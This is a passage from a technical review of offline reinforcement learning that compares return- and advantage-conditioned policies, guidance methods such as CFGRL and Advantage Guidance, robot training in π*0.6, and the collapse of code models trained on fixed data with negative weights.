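*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) introduces ESPER, a method that tries to remove the effect of luck from the return labels. ESPER sorts trajectories into groups that help to predict the actions but not the environment's random responses, then labels each trajectory with its group's average return. Successful and failed throws end up in the same group, labelled 0.1. On a version of the board game Connect Four with a random opponent, ESPER scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for Decision Transformer and 0.61 for CQL. On the number puzzle 2048, they scored 0.81, 0.57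 and 0.70 respectively. ESPER is less simple than the original approach because its group averages are learned estimates of value.

### Returns that nobody recorded

Return labels also make it difficult to stitch together parts of different logs. Suppose some logs start with a closed drawer. Operators opened it in half of them but never put the cube inside, so all of these logs have a return of 0. Other logs start with the drawer open and end with the cube inside, for a return of 1. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 has no examples to imitate when the drawer is closed, and one conditioned on 0 opens the drawer only half the time. A SARSA critic handles this easily. The second set of logs gives the open-drawer state a positive value, and bootstrapping, which also spreads errors over time steps, passes that value back to the action that opened the drawer.

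Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that conditioning on return can require an enormous dataset even in a deterministic task. In their example, the better first move leads to a state where the behavior policy β acts well 10% of the time and earns 1 each time it does. The worse first move leads to a state where β acts well half the time and earns 0.5 each time. To collect a total of k, β must act well k times after the better move, with a probability proportional to 0.1ᵏ, or 2k times after the worse one, with a probability proportional to 0.25ᵏ. Most trajectories with a given total therefore began with the worse move. The better move is more likely only for totals above H/2, where H is the horizon, and with 20 steps fewer than one trajectory in ten billion exceeds that total. A value-based method only needs the data to cover the individual transitions.

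On most of the D4RL datasets tested, TD3+BC and IQL did better than return conditioning, most clearly on AntMaze. Decision Transformer beat both on a dataset of only 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand manipulating a pen, where TD3+BC was very unstable. With 5,000 expert trajectories for the same task, the performance of the value-based methods recovered.

### Advantage as the label

Labelling actions with their advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), addresses both problems. In the throwing example, the average value is 0.5, so lowering the cube has an advantage of +0.4 and throwing it has −0.4, regardless of how a particular throw turned out. In the grip example, the advantages are +0.72 and −0.08. Conditioning the policy on the higher advantage selects the better action in both cases. If the critic bootstraps, the labels can also credit the action that opens the drawer.

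Conditioning on advantage requires a learned critic, whose errors affect the advantage labels. The critic can still be fully decoupled from policy learning, because it can finish training before it labels any data.

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, go further than simply asking for a good label. They consider policies of the form

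$$\pi_w(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\beta(a\mid s)\,f\big(A(s,a)\big)^{w}$$

where f is never negative and increases with the advantage. Such a policy moves probability from worse actions to better ones in every state. If the advantages are exact, it is therefore at least as good as β.

To sample from such a policy, they borrow classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation that exaggerates the effect of a label. Their method, CFGRL, labels an action o = 1 if its advantage is at least zero. It hides the label in a tenth of the training examples, so that one flow-matching network learns both the plain clone and the labelled policy. Each sampling step then uses the velocity

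$$v=v(s,a,t,\varnothing)+w\,\big[v(s,a,t,o{=}1)-v(s,a,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

where ∅ means no label. With w = 0 this is the clone, and with w = 1 it is the labelled policy. A larger w extrapolates beyond both, so if the two velocities are 0.4 and 0.5, w = 3 gives 0.7. As with N in best-of-N selection, engineers can change w without retraining.

The theory doesn't explain why a w above 1 should help with this yes-or-no label, because f is then either 0 or 1, and raising either to a power leaves it unchanged. Frans and colleagues acknowledge this and report that w makes a difference anyway. With the same IQL critic for every method, CFGRL averaged 37% on nine OGBench tasks, compared with 28% for advantage-weighted regression with a diffusion policy. Each task had only four seeds, and some individual scores varied by more than 40 points.

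They also used guidance without a critic. Cloning with a future state as the label already weights β's actions by their chance of reaching that state, and this chance acts as a value. Guidance with w = 3 strengthens the weighting, and it raised the average success rate of a two-level cloned policy from 28% to 41% over 17 goal-reaching tasks.

### Policies that ignore the label

A yes-or-no label discards how good an action was. Using the advantage itself as the label should keep that information, but Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, found that the label's value has little effect on the actions the trained policy produces. On 20 OGBench tasks, conditioning on different advantages often produced actions with about the same advantage, as estimated by the critic. Conditioning on any advantage between 0.5 and 3 standard deviations above the average gave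 about the same success rate.

They took two measurements to find out why. First, they computed the gradient of the training loss with the true labels and with random ones. The two gradients pointed in almost the same direction, so training hardly depended on the labels. Second, they compared how far the action moved when the label changed from the 10th to the 90th percentile with how far it moved when only the sampling noise changed. By squared distance, changing the label had less than half the effect of changing the noise. Replacing the network with a transformer more than twice as large didn't solve the problem.

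The likely reason is that continuous data rarely contain two actions for the same state, which also weakens advantage-weighted regression. If the state alone is enough to predict the recorded action, conditioning on the label does not lower the loss.

### Matching an advantage or maximising it

Even a policy that responds to the label can have the wrong target. Suppose the label y equals the advantage plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Zhou and Levine show that standard guidance then samples from

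$$\beta(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{w\,\big(y-A(s,a)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

This favours actions whose advantage is close to y and penalises those above it as much as those below. Their correction, contrastive guidance, compares how likely the policy makes an action under a high label y₊ and under a low label y₋. It aims at a policy proportional to

$$\beta(a\mid s)\,\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s,y_+)}{\pi(a\mid s,y_-)}\right)^{w}$$

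The squared advantages cancel in the ratio, which leaves β(a|s)·exp(w(y₊ − y₋)A(s,a)/σ²). This is the same target as in advantage-weighted regression, and the weight on an action always increases with its advantage. The table shows the factor by which each rule multiplies an action's probability before normalisation, with σ = 1.

| Advantage of the action | Standard guidance, y = 1, w = 1 | Standard guidance, y = 1, w = 4 | Contrastive guidance, labels 1 and −1, w = 1 |
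|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 54.6 |

The formula predicts the direction of the correction better than its strength. In the OGBench experiments, σ was 0.1, the labels were 1 and −1, and w was at least 1. Under the formula, these settings would multiply the odds of an action by e²⁰⁰ for each standard deviation of advantage, almost eliminating the pull towards β. The trained networks evidently respond much more weakly, since performance still depends on w and usually declines when w is too large.

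### Imagined actions

Zhou and Levine's full method, Advantage Guidance, changes the training in two ways so that the policy responds to its label. The first change is a residual policy, in which one network learns the plain clone's velocity and a second network, which sees the label, learns only a correction to it. Because the first network already predicts whatever the state determines, training pushes the second network more strongly to use the label.

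The second change compares several actions in each state. For every recorded action, the clone generates seven more in the same state, and the critic estimates the advantage of all eight. The method standardises these advantages within the state and trains the correction on all eight actions. Each change made the policy more responsive and more successful, and combining them worked best. With both changes, the label affected the action more than the sampling noise did.

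Training on imagined actions is somewhat less safe than training only on recorded ones, because the policy now relies on critic estimates that can't be checked against recorded outcomes. In the earlier example, the clone threw the cube 2% of the time and the critic overvalued throwing at 0.95. With seven imagined actions, there is a 13% chance that at least one is a throw, which then gets the highest label in the state. The error affects only the policy, because the IQL critic's targets never include an imagined action. However, best-of-N selection can raise an action's probability by at most a factor of N, while guidance has no such limit.

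All methods in the main comparison use an IQL critic with the same settings. The comparison covers 20 OGBench tasks and six from OCBench, a newer benchmark whose data come from near-expert policies and imitate human demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent over ten seeds. EDP trains an actor with the critic's gradient, and QGF uses that gradient to steer a behavior-cloned policy at run time. The fifth method uses the advantage as a label without either change.

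| Environment (tasks) | Advantage Guidance | EDP | QGF | CFGRL | Plain advantage label | Weighted regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube (5) | 94.9 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 84.9 | 91.8 | 87.9 |
| Two cubes (5) | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Scene (5) | 86.0 | 73.8 | 69.0 | 92.9 | 91.5 | 84.7 |
| 9-button puzzle (5) | 79.3 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| OCBench, one block (1) | 95.9 | 79.5 | 81.8 | 77.9 | 73.5 | 61.6 |
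| OCBench, two blocks (2) | 91.4 | 84.0 | 50.2 | 76.5 | 61.8 | 35.4 |
| OCBench, chamber (3) | 73.3 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 61.8 | 46.3 | 39.5 |
| Mean of 26 tasks | 70.7 | 62.4 | 58.3 | 50.7 | 49.2 | 43.5 |

Advantage Guidance has the best average, but it trails on one-block Cube and on Scene. The Scene deficit comes from a single task, where it reached 38%; it averaged 98% on the other four. The one-block results aren't fully comparable, because Advantage Guidance trained for 100,000 steps there and the other methods trained for a million.

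On the puzzle, the three methods in the table that use the critic only at recorded actions all scored below 3%, while the three that also use it at generated actions scored above 63%. This suggests that the gain here comes more from information about actions missing from the data than from supervised training, although only the ablations vary one component at a time.

Best-of-N selection, which the table omits, did slightly better than Advantage Guidance on OGBench when N was large, but it required much more computation. On OCBench, it did worse for every N. Contrastive guidance did about as well on OGBench as standard guidance or simply conditioning on a high advantage. It mattered on OCBench, where the data were narrow, high advantages fell outside the range of the training labels, and conditioning on them sharply reduced performance.

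The OCBench critics used an expectile of 0.5, so they evaluated only the behavior policy β, as in a one-step method. Several of Advantage Guidance's largest leads over the other methods therefore came from a single policy improvement step.

### Advantage labels over repeated rounds on real robots

The company Physical Intelligence has used advantage labels to train a large robot model, π∗0.6, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a training method that alternates between learning and collecting data. Each round has three steps:

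1. The robots attempt the task with the current policy. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. The new data join all the earlier data.
2. A value network learns to predict the observed return from each moment onwards. The reward is −1 per step with a large penalty for failure, so the value mostly reflects the time left until success.
3. The policy learns to predict the recorded actions, with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input. Human corrections always count as positive.

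Within a round, value learning is fully decoupled from policy learning. The value network learns from returns that the robots obtained, so the policy in training can't affect it. It also doesn't bootstrap, so its errors can't build up over time steps. Both networks restart from their pre-trained versions in every round, which the researchers found useful for avoiding drift. Restarting also removes one way for a critic to inherit its predecessor's mistakes.

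Between rounds, the policy influences the values only through new data. If the value network overestimates the value of states in which the robot holds a cup at a risky angle, the next policy reaches those states more often, and the dropped cups enter the next value network's training data, a correction that a fixed dataset can't provide.

Luck can still affect the labels. The advantage of an action is the reward over the next 50 steps, about one second, plus the change in estimated value over that time, so a throw that happens to land within that second gets a high advantage. A yes-or-no label limits the harm if its threshold is moderate. In the throwing example, a threshold of zero gives a positive label to every careful placement and a tenth of the throws, so a policy conditioned on the positive label places the cube carefully 91% of the time. If only the top 5% of actions counted as positive,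 all of them would be throws. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robots' attempts was positive. They lowered this to about 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy already succeeded often but was slow.

Data from the robots more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate on both. In a test without human corrections, two rounds of 300 attempts raised hourly successes at folding T-shirts and shorts by 50%. For box assembly, hourly successes fell after the first round but reached about twice their starting level after the second.

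Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same robot data with advantage-weighted regression and with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. Both performed far worse than the labelled policy on the T-shirt and shorts task. This is good evidence that the labels are an effective way to use the data, but the comparisons don't include plain cloning of the robots' new attempts, which would show how much the labels added beyond the data itself. The results also cover only two rounds, so it is unknown whether performance would keep improving over many more.

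## Code models trained repeatedly on fixed data

Every collapse described so far involved value estimates, so none shows whether a policy can collapse without a critic. Researchers can test this with language models, which can be trained on recorded answers and scores without any value estimates. Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) trained six code-writing models this way in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*. At each model's best learning rate, five of the six improved and then lost most or all of their gains.

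### Training on old submissions

The data come from CodeNet, a collection of programs that people submitted as solutions to programming problems, with the result of running each one. Anand and colleagues kept 8,321 Python submissions to 609 problems. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test, −0.1 if it fails a test, −0.5 if it crashes or runs out of time, and −1 if it doesn't compile.

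Training compares four submissions to the same problem, always including a correct one and an incorrect one. The method subtracts the average reward of the other three from each reward, then standardises the results within the group. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, this gives each program y_i the weight

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The loss is

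$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat A_i\,\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where x_i is the problem. If the four rewards are 1, −0.1, −0.5 and −1, the weights are about 1.56, 0.07, −0.48 and −1.15. The weights in a group always sum to zero, so negative weights are as large in total as positive ones.

This method never learns a value function. The weights come entirely from recorded rewards, so changes in the model don't affect them. As with policies conditioned on observed returns, iterative error exploitation and value errors that grow over time steps can't occur.

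The table shows the percentage of problems in MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, that each model solved on the first attempt. An epoch is one pass over the data, and "0.5B" means half a billion parameters.

| Model | Learning rate | Before training | Best result | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 3×10⁻⁵ | 0 | 48 (epoch 4) | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 3×10⁻⁵ | 13 | 54 (epoch 2) | 0 |
| Qwen 7B | 1×10⁻⁵ | 64 | 79 (epoch 1) | 0 |
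| DeepSeek 1.3B | 2×10⁻⁶ | 56 | 57 (epoch 5) | 57 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 2×10⁻⁵ | 3 | 34 (epoch 4) | 11 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 3×10⁻⁵ | 0 | 9 (epoch 1) | 0 |

Training for all ten epochs took between 35 minutes and about six and a half hours on one graphics processor. The largest gain, Qwen 0.5B's rise from 0 to 48, probably overstates how much the model learned about programming. In two examples from the study, the untrained model repeated the instructions and then produced unrelated words, so much of the gain may come from learning to answer with code. On the harder APPS problems, its first-attempt success rate rose by only 1.7 points at the easiest level and by less than a point at the other two. Anand and colleagues also used the benchmark itself to pick the best epoch. In a later experiment with the same settings, the best checkpoint reached 42.

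### The collapse and its warning signs

Qwen 0.5B solved 0, 17, 46, 48, 38, 9, 0, 16, 0 and 2% of the problems after epochs one through ten. A lower learning rate delayed both the gains and the fall. At 1×10⁻⁵, the model reached 33% in the eighth epoch and ended at 23%, and at 2×10⁻⁶ it never solved any problems. DeepSeek 1.3B is a partial exception because it stayed near its starting level at low learning rates, but it had little to gain. At 5×10⁻⁵, it also fell to zero by the seventh epoch.

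To diagnose the collapse, Anand and colleagues tracked the probabilities that the models gave to tokens in the recorded programs. The variance of the log-probabilities stayed below 0.12 at the lowest learning rates but ended above 3,000 in two runs that collapsed to zero. Because log-probabilities can't exceed 0, a variance that large means the models gave some recorded tokens a probability below 10⁻⁴⁹.

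They also measured the gap between a model's highest logit and the logit of the recorded token. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The gap started near zero, so the models' preferred tokens were mostly the ones people had written. It then grew for both correct and incorrect programs, usually faster for incorrect ones. Anand and colleagues conclude that the growing gap on incorrect programs is a main cause of the collapse.

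The gap and the collapse tend to occur together in these measurements, but that doesn't show that one causes the other. DeepSeek 6.7B fell from 34% to 5% in three epochs even though its gap on incorrect programs wasn't the larger one.

Anand and colleagues recommend a learning rate between 1×10⁻⁵ and 5×10⁻⁵, several epochs, and stopping when the variance and the gap indicate a problem. Like the rule for stopping CQL by its average Q-value, this stopping rule requires only quantities from training. But they give no threshold, and the variance also rises while a model is improving. With code, engineers can do a simpler check by running each checkpoint's programs on held-out problems.

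New data helped only briefly. Anand and colleagues took the checkpoint that scored 42% and continued training it on different submissions to the same problems. The score rose to 46% after one epoch but fell to 1% after ten. With a second replacement set, it went from 45% to 31%. The logit gap returned to near zero after the submissions changed, which suggests that training had moved the model away from the particular programs it reused more than from human code in general.

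### Why negative weights have no limit

Two features of this training could cause a collapse without a critic: repeated passes over a small dataset, and negative weights. To see the problem with negative weights, write p for the probability of one recorded program. Its contribution to the loss is

$$\ell(p)=-\hat A\log p$$

With a weight of +1, the contribution to the loss is −log p, which has a minimum of 0 at p = 1. With a weight of −1, it is log p, which falls without limit as p approaches 0. Lowering p from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ reduces the loss by about 23, as much as lowering it from 1 to 10⁻¹⁰. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by suppressing a program that the model already has almost no chance of writing.

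The gradient shows the same difference. For a recorded token a with logit z_a,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_a}=-\hat A\,\big(1-\pi(a)\big)$$

When a token's weight is positive, the gradient fades as the token's probability approaches 1, but when the weight is negative, the gradient approaches full strength as the probability approaches 0. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that reusing a negative example never weakens its push on the policy's outputs. The loss doesn't specify what the model should write instead, and because all tokens share the same network weights, that push can damage good answers too.

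Online training mostly avoids the problem because, as Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, answers that the model has learned to avoid rarely appear in new data. A fixed dataset still contains those answers, so the model keeps training on them.

Weights that sum to zero don't prevent this. *ASymPO* (2026) describes how positive and negative examples can drift to different probability scales, so their contributions to the loss no longer balance. If a good program has an average log-probability of −0.1 per token and a bad one −10, weights of +1 and −1 give contributions of 0.1 and −10.

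### Separating negative weights from repetition

Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a general language model, on arithmetic word problems. The model first generated 16 solutions to each problem. These solutions became a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for correct solutions and −1 for incorrect ones. Training with these rewards as weights worked well at first, but by the end most of the model's outputs no longer contained a readable answer. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable.

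The collapse happened within a single pass over the data, with only about a third of the solutions incorrect. It therefore requires neither repeated passes nor an equal balance of positive and negative weights. If a wrong solution never appears with a positive weight, training can lower the loss without limit by reducing that solution's probability, even if correct solutions greatly outnumber it.

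Training repeatedly on the same data is less dangerous when all the weights are positive. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang and Chen, 2026) describes repeated steps on reward-weighted data as moving the model towards a fixed target distribution. The model can over-fit that target, as happens with advantage-weighted regression, but the updates don't push it towards ever more extreme probabilities.

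Anand and colleagues do not report a run trained on the accepted programs alone, so over-fitting may have contributed to the collapse of the code models. The most direct test would be such a run at the same learning rate for the same ten epochs. If performance levelled off or declined only slightly, the negative weights would be the main cause of the collapse.

### Limiting the push

One remedy is to add a constant δ to every weight, which has the same effect as lowering the baseline that the method subtracts from the rewards:

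$$\sum_i(\hat A_i+\delta)\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i)=\sum_i\hat A_i\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i)+\delta\sum_i\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The last term is behaviour cloning. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) study this shift in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the shift to the pessimism of offline methods, since it keeps the policy near the data. But in the earlier group of four programs, δ must be at least 1.15 to remove every negative weight, and the method then no longer pushes down the probability of any program.

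Le Roux and colleagues instead multiply each negative weight by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original probability, capped at 1, so the answer affects training less as it becomes less likely. This kept training stable and gave substantially better results than using only correct solutions, so bad examples can be useful if their influence is limited.

*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces log p with p for bad answers, which also bounds the loss. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks to 37.0%, compared with 25.6% for training on correct answers alone. However, the training on correct answers alone used a learning rate five times as high, which may account for some of the difference.

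### Learning values for text first

Another approach to text is to learn values and leave the supervised model unchanged. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) adapts IQL to do this. The method, ILQL, learns Q and V for each token from recorded dialogues or comments, and a separate copy of the language model learns by plain cloning. At run time, ILQL multiplies the clone's probability for each possible next token by exp(wA), where A is the token's advantage and w sets the critic's influence, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Advantage-weighted regression has the same target, but ILQL can compute it directly, without training another policy, because a language model has a finite list of tokens. Since the clone gives some probability to very unlikely tokens, whose values may be wrong, ILQL also adds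 a small CQL penalty to the critic.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on a dialogue task in which the model asks questions about a hidden image and loses points for questions that get a yes-or-no answer. The table gives each method's best score and how much its score varied across settings.

| Method | Best score | Standard deviation across settings |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.57 | 0.46 |
| ILQL values, advantage-weighted regression | −5.96 | 2.82 |
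| One-step method | −5.91 | 0.35 |
| CQL | −7.32 | 1.98 |
| Cloning | −10.85 | – |

Training a policy by advantage-weighted regression made the result about six times as sensitive to the settings as using the same values to adjust the behavior-cloned policy. Snell and colleagues suspect that the exponential weights made the gradients too noisy. Anand and colleagues cite instability in ILQL as a reason to train the policy directly, but much of that instability came from a policy extraction method that ILQL avoids.

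These figures measure sensitivity to settings, so they don't show whether ILQL's performance would last through much longer training. In *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024), ILQL scored below supervised fine-tuning on four of six types of simulated household task and above it on only one.

Hong and colleagues' method, Q-SFT, represents values as token probabilities and learns them with a weighted version of cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. It beat ILQL on all six types of task. They attribute this partly to avoiding regression towards moving targets, which they consider unstable in large networks. Q-SFT's targets still contain a maximum over next tokens, so its value learning is less decoupled than ILQL's.

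### From text to control

The code study shows that a rise and fall in performance doesn't by itself indicate that a policy is exploiting a critic's errors. It can't show how often collapses in control tasks have other causes. Each program has one final reward that doesn't depend on later behaviour, whereas a robot's critic has to estimate what follows each action.

Many of the control methods described earlier, including behaviour cloning, advantage-weighted regression and policies conditioned on a label, can't fail through unbounded negative weights because they never give a recorded action a negative weight. The updates in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' gridworld experiments have no negative weights either, since they multiply each action's probability by a positive factor, but the policies still got worse. Repeated improvement on false rewards is therefore a separate cause of collapse.

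A control method that uses negative weights can fail faster than a language model, whose log-probability gradient with respect to the logits is bounded. For a Gaussian policy with mean μ and fixed standard deviation σ, the gradient of the log-probability of an action a with respect to the mean is (a − μ)/σ², which grows in magnitude as the policy moves away from a bad action.

Huo and colleagues calculate where such a Gaussian policy settles. Let m₊ and m₋ be the weighted averages of the good and bad recorded actions in a state, and let ρ be the total negative weight divided by the total positive weight. If ρ is below 1, the mean settles at

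$$\mu=m_{+}+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,(m_{+}-m_{-})$$

With m₊ = 0.2 and m₋ = 0, the policy settles at 0.4 for ρ = 0.5 and at 2.0 for ρ = 0.9. It never settles at ρ = 1, the balance used in the code study.

In a test of the mechanism on a simple task with continuous actions, fixed data and fixed weights, removing the influence of bad actions close to the policy barely reduced the number of collapses, while removing or capping the influence of distant bad actions eliminated collapses. Moderate negative weights led to better performance than positive weights alone, but stronger negative weights reduced performance.

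Evidence from standard control benchmarks is less direct. On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, Huo and colleagues found that the gradient from a bad action grew roughly in proportion to the action's distance from the policy. This shows that the conditions for this failure exist in those tasks, but not that it caused any collapse there, because they took the measurements without updating the policy.
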